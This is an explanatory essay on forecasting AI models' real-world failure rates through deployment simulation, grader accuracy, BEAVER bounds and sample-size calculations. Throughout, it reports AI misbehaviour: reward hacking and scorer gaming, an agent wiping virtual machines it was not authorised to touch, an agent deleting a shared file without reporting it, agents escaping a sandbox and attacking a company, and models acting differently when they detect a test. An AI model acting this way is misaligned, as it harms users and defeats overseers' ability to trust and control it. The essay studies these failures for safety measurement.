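System instructions are text that a developer or business customer places before the conversation, for example to make the model act as a pharmacy's assistant. The developer knows its own instructions but has to estimate what customers will write. The wording of these instructions can have a large effect on the model's behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more under a stricter set of instructions. The 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so each model's rate under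 each set rests on only 23 runs, and some of the four apparent reversals could be chance.

Instructions count as variability because they are in place before the model answers. The ship example suggests checking each important version separately. Suppose the invented assistant answers 950 million general prompts a month with 0.5 severe failures per 100 million, and 50 million pharmacy prompts with 8 per 100 million. The total is 8.75 failures a month, which is under the limit of ten. But the pharmacy version fails at eight times the permitted rate, and the general version's lower rate does not protect pharmacy users.

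Tool results are the web pages, files and program outputs that an agent reads as it works. What an agent reads can change its behaviour greatly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Developers can record ordinary tool results, but they usually have to invent those that would lead to a serious failure. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before OpenAI released the model. Language models simulated an entire cybersecurity exercise, including the results of every action Astra took. AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often Astra would attack in real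 use, because opportunities to attack may not be as common in the simulation as in reality.

Testers also have to invent most of a user's replies over several turns, because those replies depend on the model's answers. A user who gets a vague answer will rephrase the question, whereas wind doesn't change in response to what a rocket did a minute earlier. A recorded conversation may stop making sense as soon as the new model answers differently from the old one. Testers can use another model to play the user, but then they need evidence that it replies as people do. Testing only single prompts can miss failures that emerge during a long conversation. In 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that began normally, and the chatbot described fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation only after a series of probing questions.

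Grader error differs from the others because it changes the measurement and not the answer. Its distribution is **estimated**, by comparing the grader's verdicts with more reliable ones. If P is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will be

P · s + (1 − P) · f

Doctors can remove the second term by reviewing everything the grader flags, but they won't see the failures it misses. If the grader catches 60% of dangerous doses, ten real failures a month will be counted as six.

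To measure s, testers need known failures. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into computing tasks, so that a program can reliably identify when an agent uses one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge with human review and other checks, and found the judge highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Planted or unambiguous cheats are probably easier to catch than ones nobody anticipated, so a grader's score on them may overstate how much cheating it catches overall. In its own review of cheating, the US standards agency NIST had people confirm every successful case it reported, but it describes the figures as detections by its current tool because the tool may have missed others.

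### Where test prompts come from

A full calculation of risk would have to include who uses the model and what they talk about. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write it as

Risk(M) = Σ P(U) · P(C | U, M) · P(o | C, U, M) · Harm(o)

where M is the model, U is the type of user, C is the conversation and o is the output. They consider this sum practically impossible to calculate. The possible users and conversations are vast in number and often undefined, representative data are hard to get, the relationships change over time, and the amount of computing grows exponentially with the number of possible conversations.

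The computing problem is less serious than it sounds, because a random sample can estimate an average without calculating every term. Rocket engineers also simulate only a sample of possible flights. A larger sample doesn't solve the other problems, which concern whether the sample resembles future use. Burden and colleagues propose instead measuring how much effort a user needs to get a harmful answer. This could identify which dangers are easiest to reach, but a developer would still need to know how many people will make that effort.

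The prompts that users sent to an earlier model are probably the best match for future use, because they contain spelling mistakes, half-finished thoughts and pasted documents in realistic proportions. But they only reflect how people used the earlier product. If the invented assistant starts accepting photographs of medicine labels, the old prompts will contain none, and the first dangerous misreading of a blurred label may happen in real use. Outsiders usually can't see these prompts, so they can't check the developer's estimate.

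Anyone can repeat a test that takes its prompts from a public chat log such as WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. But people who know their conversations could be published may avoid asking about an overdose, an affair or a crime, so even a large log of real conversations can contain too few of the prompts that matter most. The conversations also took place with older models, and people bring different tasks to more capable ones.

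When real prompts are scarce, developers can ask a model to write them. It can quickly produce thousands of questions about children's medicines, but the mix will reflect what that model tends to write. Some of the prompts also won't test what they should. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduced 8,993 model-generated tasks, only some of which allowed cheating to succeed. Human checks found that 88% of the tasks that allowed it reliably worked as intended, compared with 64% of those that didn't. The random wind profiles that engineers use over oceans are also artificial, but meteorologists can compare the model behind them with measured winds. Developers have far fewer measurements to check whether an artificial set of prompts has the right share from desperate parents or confused pharmacists.

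A formally defined set specifies exactly which prompts it contains and how likely each one is. For example, it could contain every combination of 50 requests and 100 system instructions, all equally likely. A tester can sample this set perfectly and make valid statistical claims about all 5,000 combinations, whether or not anyone would ever send those prompts.

### BEAVER: a guarantee for a defined set of prompts

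*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses sets of this kind and the known probabilities of the model's answers to calculate limits on the per-prompt failure probability. The program builds a tree of possible answers instead of drawing them at random. It starts from an empty answer and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer, using the model's probabilities for the next fragment. It automatically checks whether each completed answer passes.

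Suppose that at some point the answers that failed the check have a total probability of V, and those that passed have a total of S. Whatever the unexplored answers turn out to be,

V ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 − S

For instance, if V = 15% and S = 60%, the failure probability must be between 15% and 40%. This range is certain for that prompt, not a statistical estimate, and further exploration can only narrow it. The program explores the most probable answers first, so the range narrows quickly and then more slowly.

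Wadhwa and colleagues tested for leaked email addresses, insecure computer code and toxic text. They paired each of 50 basic requests (32 for code) with 100 to 200 hostile system instructions, then drew 300 combinations at random for each task. They ran these on five models whose inner workings are public, and classed a prompt as risky if its failure probability was above 10%.

The 300 prompts are a random sample, so the result extends to the whole defined set with a stated confidence. On toxic text, BEAVER classed 54 of the 300 (18%) as risky for the model Qwen3-4B, which gives 95% confidence that at least 14% of the whole set is risky for that model. For three other models, this lower bound was between 83% and 90%. The lower bound for every model was at least 27% on insecure code and at least 42% on leaked addresses.

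BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a sampling method with the same computing budget. But that method also had to prove its results with certainty, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew and gained nothing from repeats. Ordinary sampling, which just counts failures, would have done better. The budget allowed about 78 full-length answers per prompt, enough to be statistically confident that a prompt with a 40% failure probability is above 10%. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is that its limits for each prompt are certain, so an unlucky sample can't make them wrong.

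The guarantee also gives only a *minimum* share of risky prompts, because Wadhwa and colleagues counted undecided prompts as not risky. Deciding that a model is safe requires a maximum. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, BEAVER classed 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left the other 143 undecided. The risky share of that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

A safe verdict would not be enough for the invented assistant either, because it means only that the failure probability is at most 10%, which is 10 million times the assistant's average limit. To use BEAVER to show that a prompt fails less than once in 100 million answers, a developer would have to leave less than 1 part in 100 million of the probability undecided. On the toxicity task, the average undecided share was between 21% and 39%, depending on the model. The answers in these tests were also at most 32 fragments long,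 perhaps two sentences, and the tree grows rapidly with length. The guarantee covers only the exact model, the defined prompts, the automatic check and the sampling settings that Wadhwa and colleagues used.

Models that reason in writing before answering are a particular problem because the reasoning can be very long. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning traces for each of ten prompts per task, then used BEAVER only on the possible answers that followed. On the coding task, the reasoning often included a secure draft of the code. But in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for another, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, which a grader that reads only the reasoning would miss.

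### Failures a test can and can't produce

Some failures are so common that a developer can count them. One is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found some form of cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan began publishing rates of reward hacking in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

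In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan repeated each version of each scenario five times, but the results are still imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not from many of the models ranked near it.

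The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model would have a rate of 4% whether it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company whose agents mostly clear shared storage would need to know which kind of model it was buying. Because Gray Swan chose the scenarios, the rate shows how models compare on them, and a company would have to reweight the results to predict its own losses.

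Other failures are rare but easy to recognise, at least for an expert. A doctor can spot an adult dose recommended for a small child, and a tester can write thousands of prompts that might produce one. The tester can therefore sample the failure but does not know how often the prompts that cause it will occur after release.

Collections of incidents help people recognise such failures but not estimate how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. That is 3.4% of the reports, but nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a report, or how many failures users never noticed. Whether 121 severe cases are alarming or reassuring depends on whether they occurred in 100,000 tasks or 100 billion.

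A collection can also be biased towards failures that leave evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the records would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

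Current tests also can't stage some failures. A test lasting a few hours can't show what happens to a patient who follows slightly bad advice for five years. It is hard to test how millions of copies of a model would affect each other in a financial crisis, because nobody can simulate the crisis convincingly. And testers can't write scenarios for failures they haven't thought of.

Failures can move out of this group after they happen. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By September, AISI was citing incidents of this kind as a reason to simulate unauthorised attacks before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Developers can now sample attacks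 like the one in July, but only because it had already happened to a real company.

### Restricting the inputs instead

A developer who can't sample an input may be able to exclude it, as rocket operators do with wind limits. The FAA also says that an operator should not launch from a ship or aircraft outside the range of scenarios already examined. The operator can follow this rule without knowing how the rocket would behave outside that range, as long as it can tell where the ship or aircraft is.

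Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car is allowed to drive its operational design domain. These might include certain streets, speeds, kinds of weather and times of day. Robotaxi companies limit their cars to particular service areas. If conditions go outside this domain, the car has to stop safely or hand control to a person.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has applied the same idea to machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to define the conditions they designed a learned component for, and to show that the training and test data cover those conditions. For a camera system that recognises runways, these could include distance, approach angle and lighting. The agency published a more detailed proposal in November 2025 and consulted on it into February 2026.

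Most of these conditions can be measured on a scale, which makes them easier to test. The FAA asks engineers to simulate at least the edges of each range, and to add cases in between where the risk might differ. If a camera system recognises a runway from 1 km and from 5 km, it will probably recognise it from 3 km, although a careful engineer would check. Language has no comparable scale. An assistant might answer correctly about a 10 kg child and a 30 kg child, then fail on a 20 kg child because the parent gave the weight in pounds in the middle of an unrelated story.

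The invented assistant could avoid this by replacing free text with fixed choices. If the user chooses one of 40 medicines, one of five forms such as tablets or syrup, and a weight in whole kilograms from 3 to 102, there are 20,000 possible inputs. If the developer also turns off random sampling and ensures that the same input always gets the same answer, two doctors can each check every answer before release. At a minute per answer, this would take each of them about 330 hours. The developer would then only have to estimate how often the doctors make mistakes. But the developer could also store the 20,000 approved answers in a table and would no longer need the model.

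Most people use an assistant because they can ask it anything, so a developer is more likely to keep free text and add a filter. Suppose 1% of the 1 billion monthly prompts ask about doses for children, and the assistant would answer one in 500 of these dangerously. Without a filter, there would be 20,000 severe failures a month. A filter that blocks all but one in 1,000 of these prompts would reduce this to 20, which is still twice the limit. That estimate also assumes that the assistant is no more likely to fail on the prompts that get past the filter, which could easily be wrong, since a strangely worded question might cause both the filter and the assistant to fail.

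## Simulating a model's release before it happens

To estimate how often a free-text assistant will fail, a developer has to predict what people will type and how the new model will answer. The developer can run the real model and only has to simulate its users, tools and other surroundings, whereas the X-33 engineers had to simulate their vehicle as well as the air.

In deployment simulation, a developer takes conversations that people had with the current model, removes the model's latest answer from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on four releases of GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). This Williams is not the author of the X-33 study.

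### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations, giving every eligible message the same chance. It keeps each conversation up to and including the drawn message. The new model then writes the next answer in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

Suppose a mother told the old model that her son had a fever, got a reply, and then asked how much syrup to give him. The new model is given all three messages and answers the question about the syrup. The simulation stops there, before her reaction. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the method can't reveal a long conversation that goes wrong because of something the new model would have written near the start.

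An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grader for each kind, and freezes the graders. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

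Freezing the graders prevents changes in grading from causing a difference between forecast and outcome. But the forecast then predicts how often the graders flag a failure rather than how often the model fails. If a grader misses four in ten dangerous doses both before and after release, the forecast may match the outcome perfectly while both rates are 40% too low.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used a GPT-5 model to grade the conversations for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

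The sample left out business accounts, employees, other companies' software that uses the models, and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, which people might choose for their most embarrassing questions, and every conversation with an attached file, such as a photograph of a blurred medicine label.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

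These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with the real rates before and after its release. All are flagged answers per 100,000:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
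| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, and it did. The last two forecasts are wrong about the direction of change.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, it is particularly important to know which failures will become more common. OpenAI's established test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation for nine kinds of harmful content over three successive releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

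Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where it had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. The simulation's lead shrinks when the smaller changes are included, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 changes and the older test right on 16. Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those the older test doesn't cover, the simulation was right on 84% of the larger changes.

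Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, and with a range that wide a method can get a high correlation just by separating common failures from rare ones. For GPT-5.4's 20 failures, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates without any simulation gives about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

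The main planned test gave a similar result. It scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast is p, and the grader flags K of N real answers, the score is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rates for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

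That average depends heavily on a few common failures. When failures are rare, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to how often the failure occurs. The penalty for a threefold error is therefore 100 times as large at 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000. Removing fabricated facts from the list would have put the simulation ahead, while removing lying about tools would have put it much further behind. A score like this is also a poor guide to safety, because the most severe failures are usually among the rarest.

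Reusing old rates can never predict a change, though, and changes are the main reason to test a new model. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The simulation has errors of its own, so when a rate changes little, the old rate is often the more accurate prediction.

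The team also revised its forecasts after the model's release. It filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, much as engineers might recalculate a landing footprint after the capsule is down but before anyone has gone to look for it. Waiting to look protects against choosing forecasts to fit the result, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait until after release to revise its forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or Challenging Prompts. The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the team then found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing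 the outcomes, Williams and colleagues don't treat the final result as confirmed.

### The 21-fold error

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate. The real rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. This failure is fairly harmless, but if the invented assistant's developer made an error of that size, it could forecast ten severe failures a month and get 210.

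The audit for new failures did better. When the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the problem beforehand. However, the team ran this test after the fact, and the failure was fairly common. They found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded with 95% confidence that no such behaviour occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. That conclusion assumes that there were at most ten new kinds to find, and that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

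To find out where the forecasts went wrong, the team ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its simulated failure rate on conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) its simulated rate on conversations from its own release, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from the change in what people asked. The second is the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the setting differs. A forecast can be correct by luck if these errors cancel, as they would if the old prompts halved the rate and the artificial setting doubled it.

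The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from what serves real users, which they have since fixed. It is encouraging that these errors came mainly from the environment, because a developer can check it before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known real rates. The developer can't measure the other error until people start using the new model.

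The effect of changing prompts may not stay small. These four releases came out within about seven months and did broadly the same job, but a model with major new abilities would attract new kinds of requests.

Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and for the typical failure they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI updated the system instructions during this period, which may explain some of the drift. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now thinks the most recent ones would probably have been better. Rocket engineers rerun their simulations with the latest wind forecast for a similar reason.

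### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

In most chats, the conversation contains nearly everything the model needs, but a coding agent may read and change hundreds of files, run programs and contact other computers. Recreating those files, programs and computers exactly as they were is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased model to the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

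Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, choosing only from tasks for which they could recover the code as it stood at the time. When the agent issues a command, the second model makes up a plausible response. It has four aids:

- the record of the original task, including any network failures
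- a copy of the code in an isolated container, where it can run commands that need no outside connection
- a database of real commands and the responses they got
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

The team tested the imitation by showing another model a real and a simulated version of the end of a task and asking which was real. The judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

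This shows that one model, GPT-5.4, could not tell the versions apart, but failures could still be more common in one of them. A more direct check was to simulate GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and compare its misbehaviour with the real record. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the rates agreed "just about, within error bars".

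### Forecasts published with new models

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It also predicts that, compared with GPT-5.5, forbidden sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and false claims of finished work will fall by about 30%. Calculator hacking did not occur in the simulation.

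Some of the predicted changes may be due to chance. OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not adjust for testing many kinds of failure at once. It reported four significant changes, but up to two would be expected even if none of the 20 kinds of failure had really changed.

The card also includes the check on the environment. Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for harmful content were no larger than chance would produce, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were larger.

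OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It said it would prioritize making such comparisons possible in future. Improving the method is reasonable, but a forecast loses much of its value if nobody can check it afterwards.

OpenAI could roughly check one forecast against real use. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol, the rate of severely misaligned actions had risen by a similar amount to the rise in the simulation. But some of the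 simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so this was a slightly easier test than predicting the behaviour of a model nobody had used.

For the next major model, the method forecast an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received 34 flags for severe misalignment in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol on the same tasks. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's rate is still about one flag in 1,600 tasks, some 60,000 times the limit of 1 in 100 million allowed for dangerous answers from the invented assistant. The two kinds of failure differ in severity, but the comparison shows how far the method's usual range is from that limit. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

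### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, which would undermine any bound based on the test. Replaying real conversations should make recognition harder, and for GPT-5.2 it did. Williams and colleagues gave records from conventional tests and from real use to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which were tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

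The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. Statements that it was being tested appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests and 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

The results for Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original records of those tasks. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original records, so part of the gap may exist because Astra mentions tests more often in general. But Sol's rate on the simulated tasks was 2.8%, also well above the original rate. OpenAI gives more weight to its real-or-simulated comparison, in which the judge chose the simulated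 version 42.6% of the time. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in simulation and in real use.

When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it knew it was being tested. However, the check can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

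### What outsiders can do

Outside auditors don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the method would work with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

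Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some graders rely on it to judge whether the model was dishonest. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat prompts also revealed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the old conversations contained none. The method can therefore reveal faults specific to a new model even when the prompts are years old.

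The simulation did worst on six failures involving tools and long tasks, such as misreporting finished work. By one measure, errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the others. The average error for misaligned behaviour was reported as a factor of 3.6, so a few extreme misses probably explain much of that gap. The simulation did poorly on these six failures because most of the WildChat conversations it used were short. About two thirds had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

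Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ranking these models by flagged answers gave the same order as Petri for 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults too. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

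A company without suitable old conversations can simulate customers instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests the agent that helps customers with their cards. One model plays the customer and reacts to each answer, and simulated tools replace the bank's systems. Unlike OpenAI's method, this produces whole conversations, so it can reveal problems that develop over several turns.

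The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions that had served customers. The simulated and real failure scores were highly correlated, but with only four versions, a random ranking would be in the right order one time in 24. Live trials give better evidence that the simulations were useful. After screening models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, Nubank tested its choice on real customers, and the share who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points.

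Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try on customers, and Alcobaça and colleagues say that it doesn't need to reproduce the real rates exactly for this purpose. A developer who must keep failures below a fixed limit needs more accurate rates, because a version that fails half as often as another may still fail a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

### The rarest failure it can measure

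Williams and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. OpenAI says that in the experiments so far, the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The invented assistant's limit of 1 in 100 million is 500 times rarer than that. If the assistant were failing at exactly the permitted rate, a simulation of 1 million prompts would have a 1% chance of containing a severe failure. At ten times that rate, the chance would be about 10%. The developer would probably see no severe failures in either case, and so could not tell a safe model from one that gives 100 dangerous answers a month.

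Sampling more of the prompts likely to cause failures, then correcting for the imbalance, could extend the range to rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions, but warn that it would not be enough for dangers that come from a new ability and that old conversations do little to trigger.

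## How many runs a bound needs

A test in which nothing goes wrong still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each run has the same chance P of failing, independently of the others. Then the chance that all N runs pass is (1 − P)ᴺ. For 100 runs, this is 37% if P is 1%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. If P is 5%, it is only 0.6%. The 90% upper limit is the value of P at which a clean test would have a 10% chance:

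(1 − P)ᴺ = 0.1, so P ≈ 2.3/N

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, and for 95% confidence it becomes 3.0. All 100 simulated lunar landings before Apollo 12 succeeded, but this shows only, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 2.3% of such landings would fail.

The invented assistant's limit is 1 severe failure in 100 million answers. To be 90% confident of meeting it, the developer needs about 230 million answers without a severe failure, or 300 million for 95% confidence. The assistant gives 230 million answers in a week, and that is nearly 180 times the number of conversations OpenAI analysed in its study of deployment simulation. Generating them would still cost only $230,000, at a tenth of a cent per answer.

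The formula works even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others. When the tester draws a fresh prompt from real use for every run, the chance of failure on each draw is the average P, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in 1,000 prompts a month. The draws have to be fresh because, if the tester instead sampled 230,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the total would still be 230 million answers, but those prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of the dangerous ones.

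The limit also applies only to the average failure rate across all prompts. If 5% of the prompts come from pharmacies, the test contains 11.5 million pharmacy prompts, and a test with no failures shows only that the pharmacy version fails less than about once in 5 million answers. To show that the pharmacy version meets the limit by itself, the developer would need 230 million pharmacy prompts.

### Passing a bad design and rejecting a good one

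NASA's engineers make the same calculation in reverse: they choose the acceptable failure rate first, then work out the number of runs. Hanson and Beard give these plans, all with a consumer risk of 10%. The last column shows the average number of failures expected from a design whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs | Failures allowed | Failures expected at the limit |
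|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 852 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.27% | 1,440 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.27% | 1,970 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 0.135% | 1,705 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.135% | 3,941 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 0.135% | 11,410 | 10 | 15.4 |

These are the two-sided and one-sided three-sigma rates. To calculate a plan that allows k failures, engineers add up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures, then find the N for which

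Σ C(N, j) · Pʲ · (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.1 (sum over j = 0 to k)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. It is tempting to allow five failures in 1,970 runs, because 0.27% of 1,970 is about five. But a design that was slightly too dangerous would then pass more than half the time. In Hanson and Beard's own example, five failures in 2,000 runs suggest a failure rate of 0.25%, but the 90% upper limit is 0.463%.

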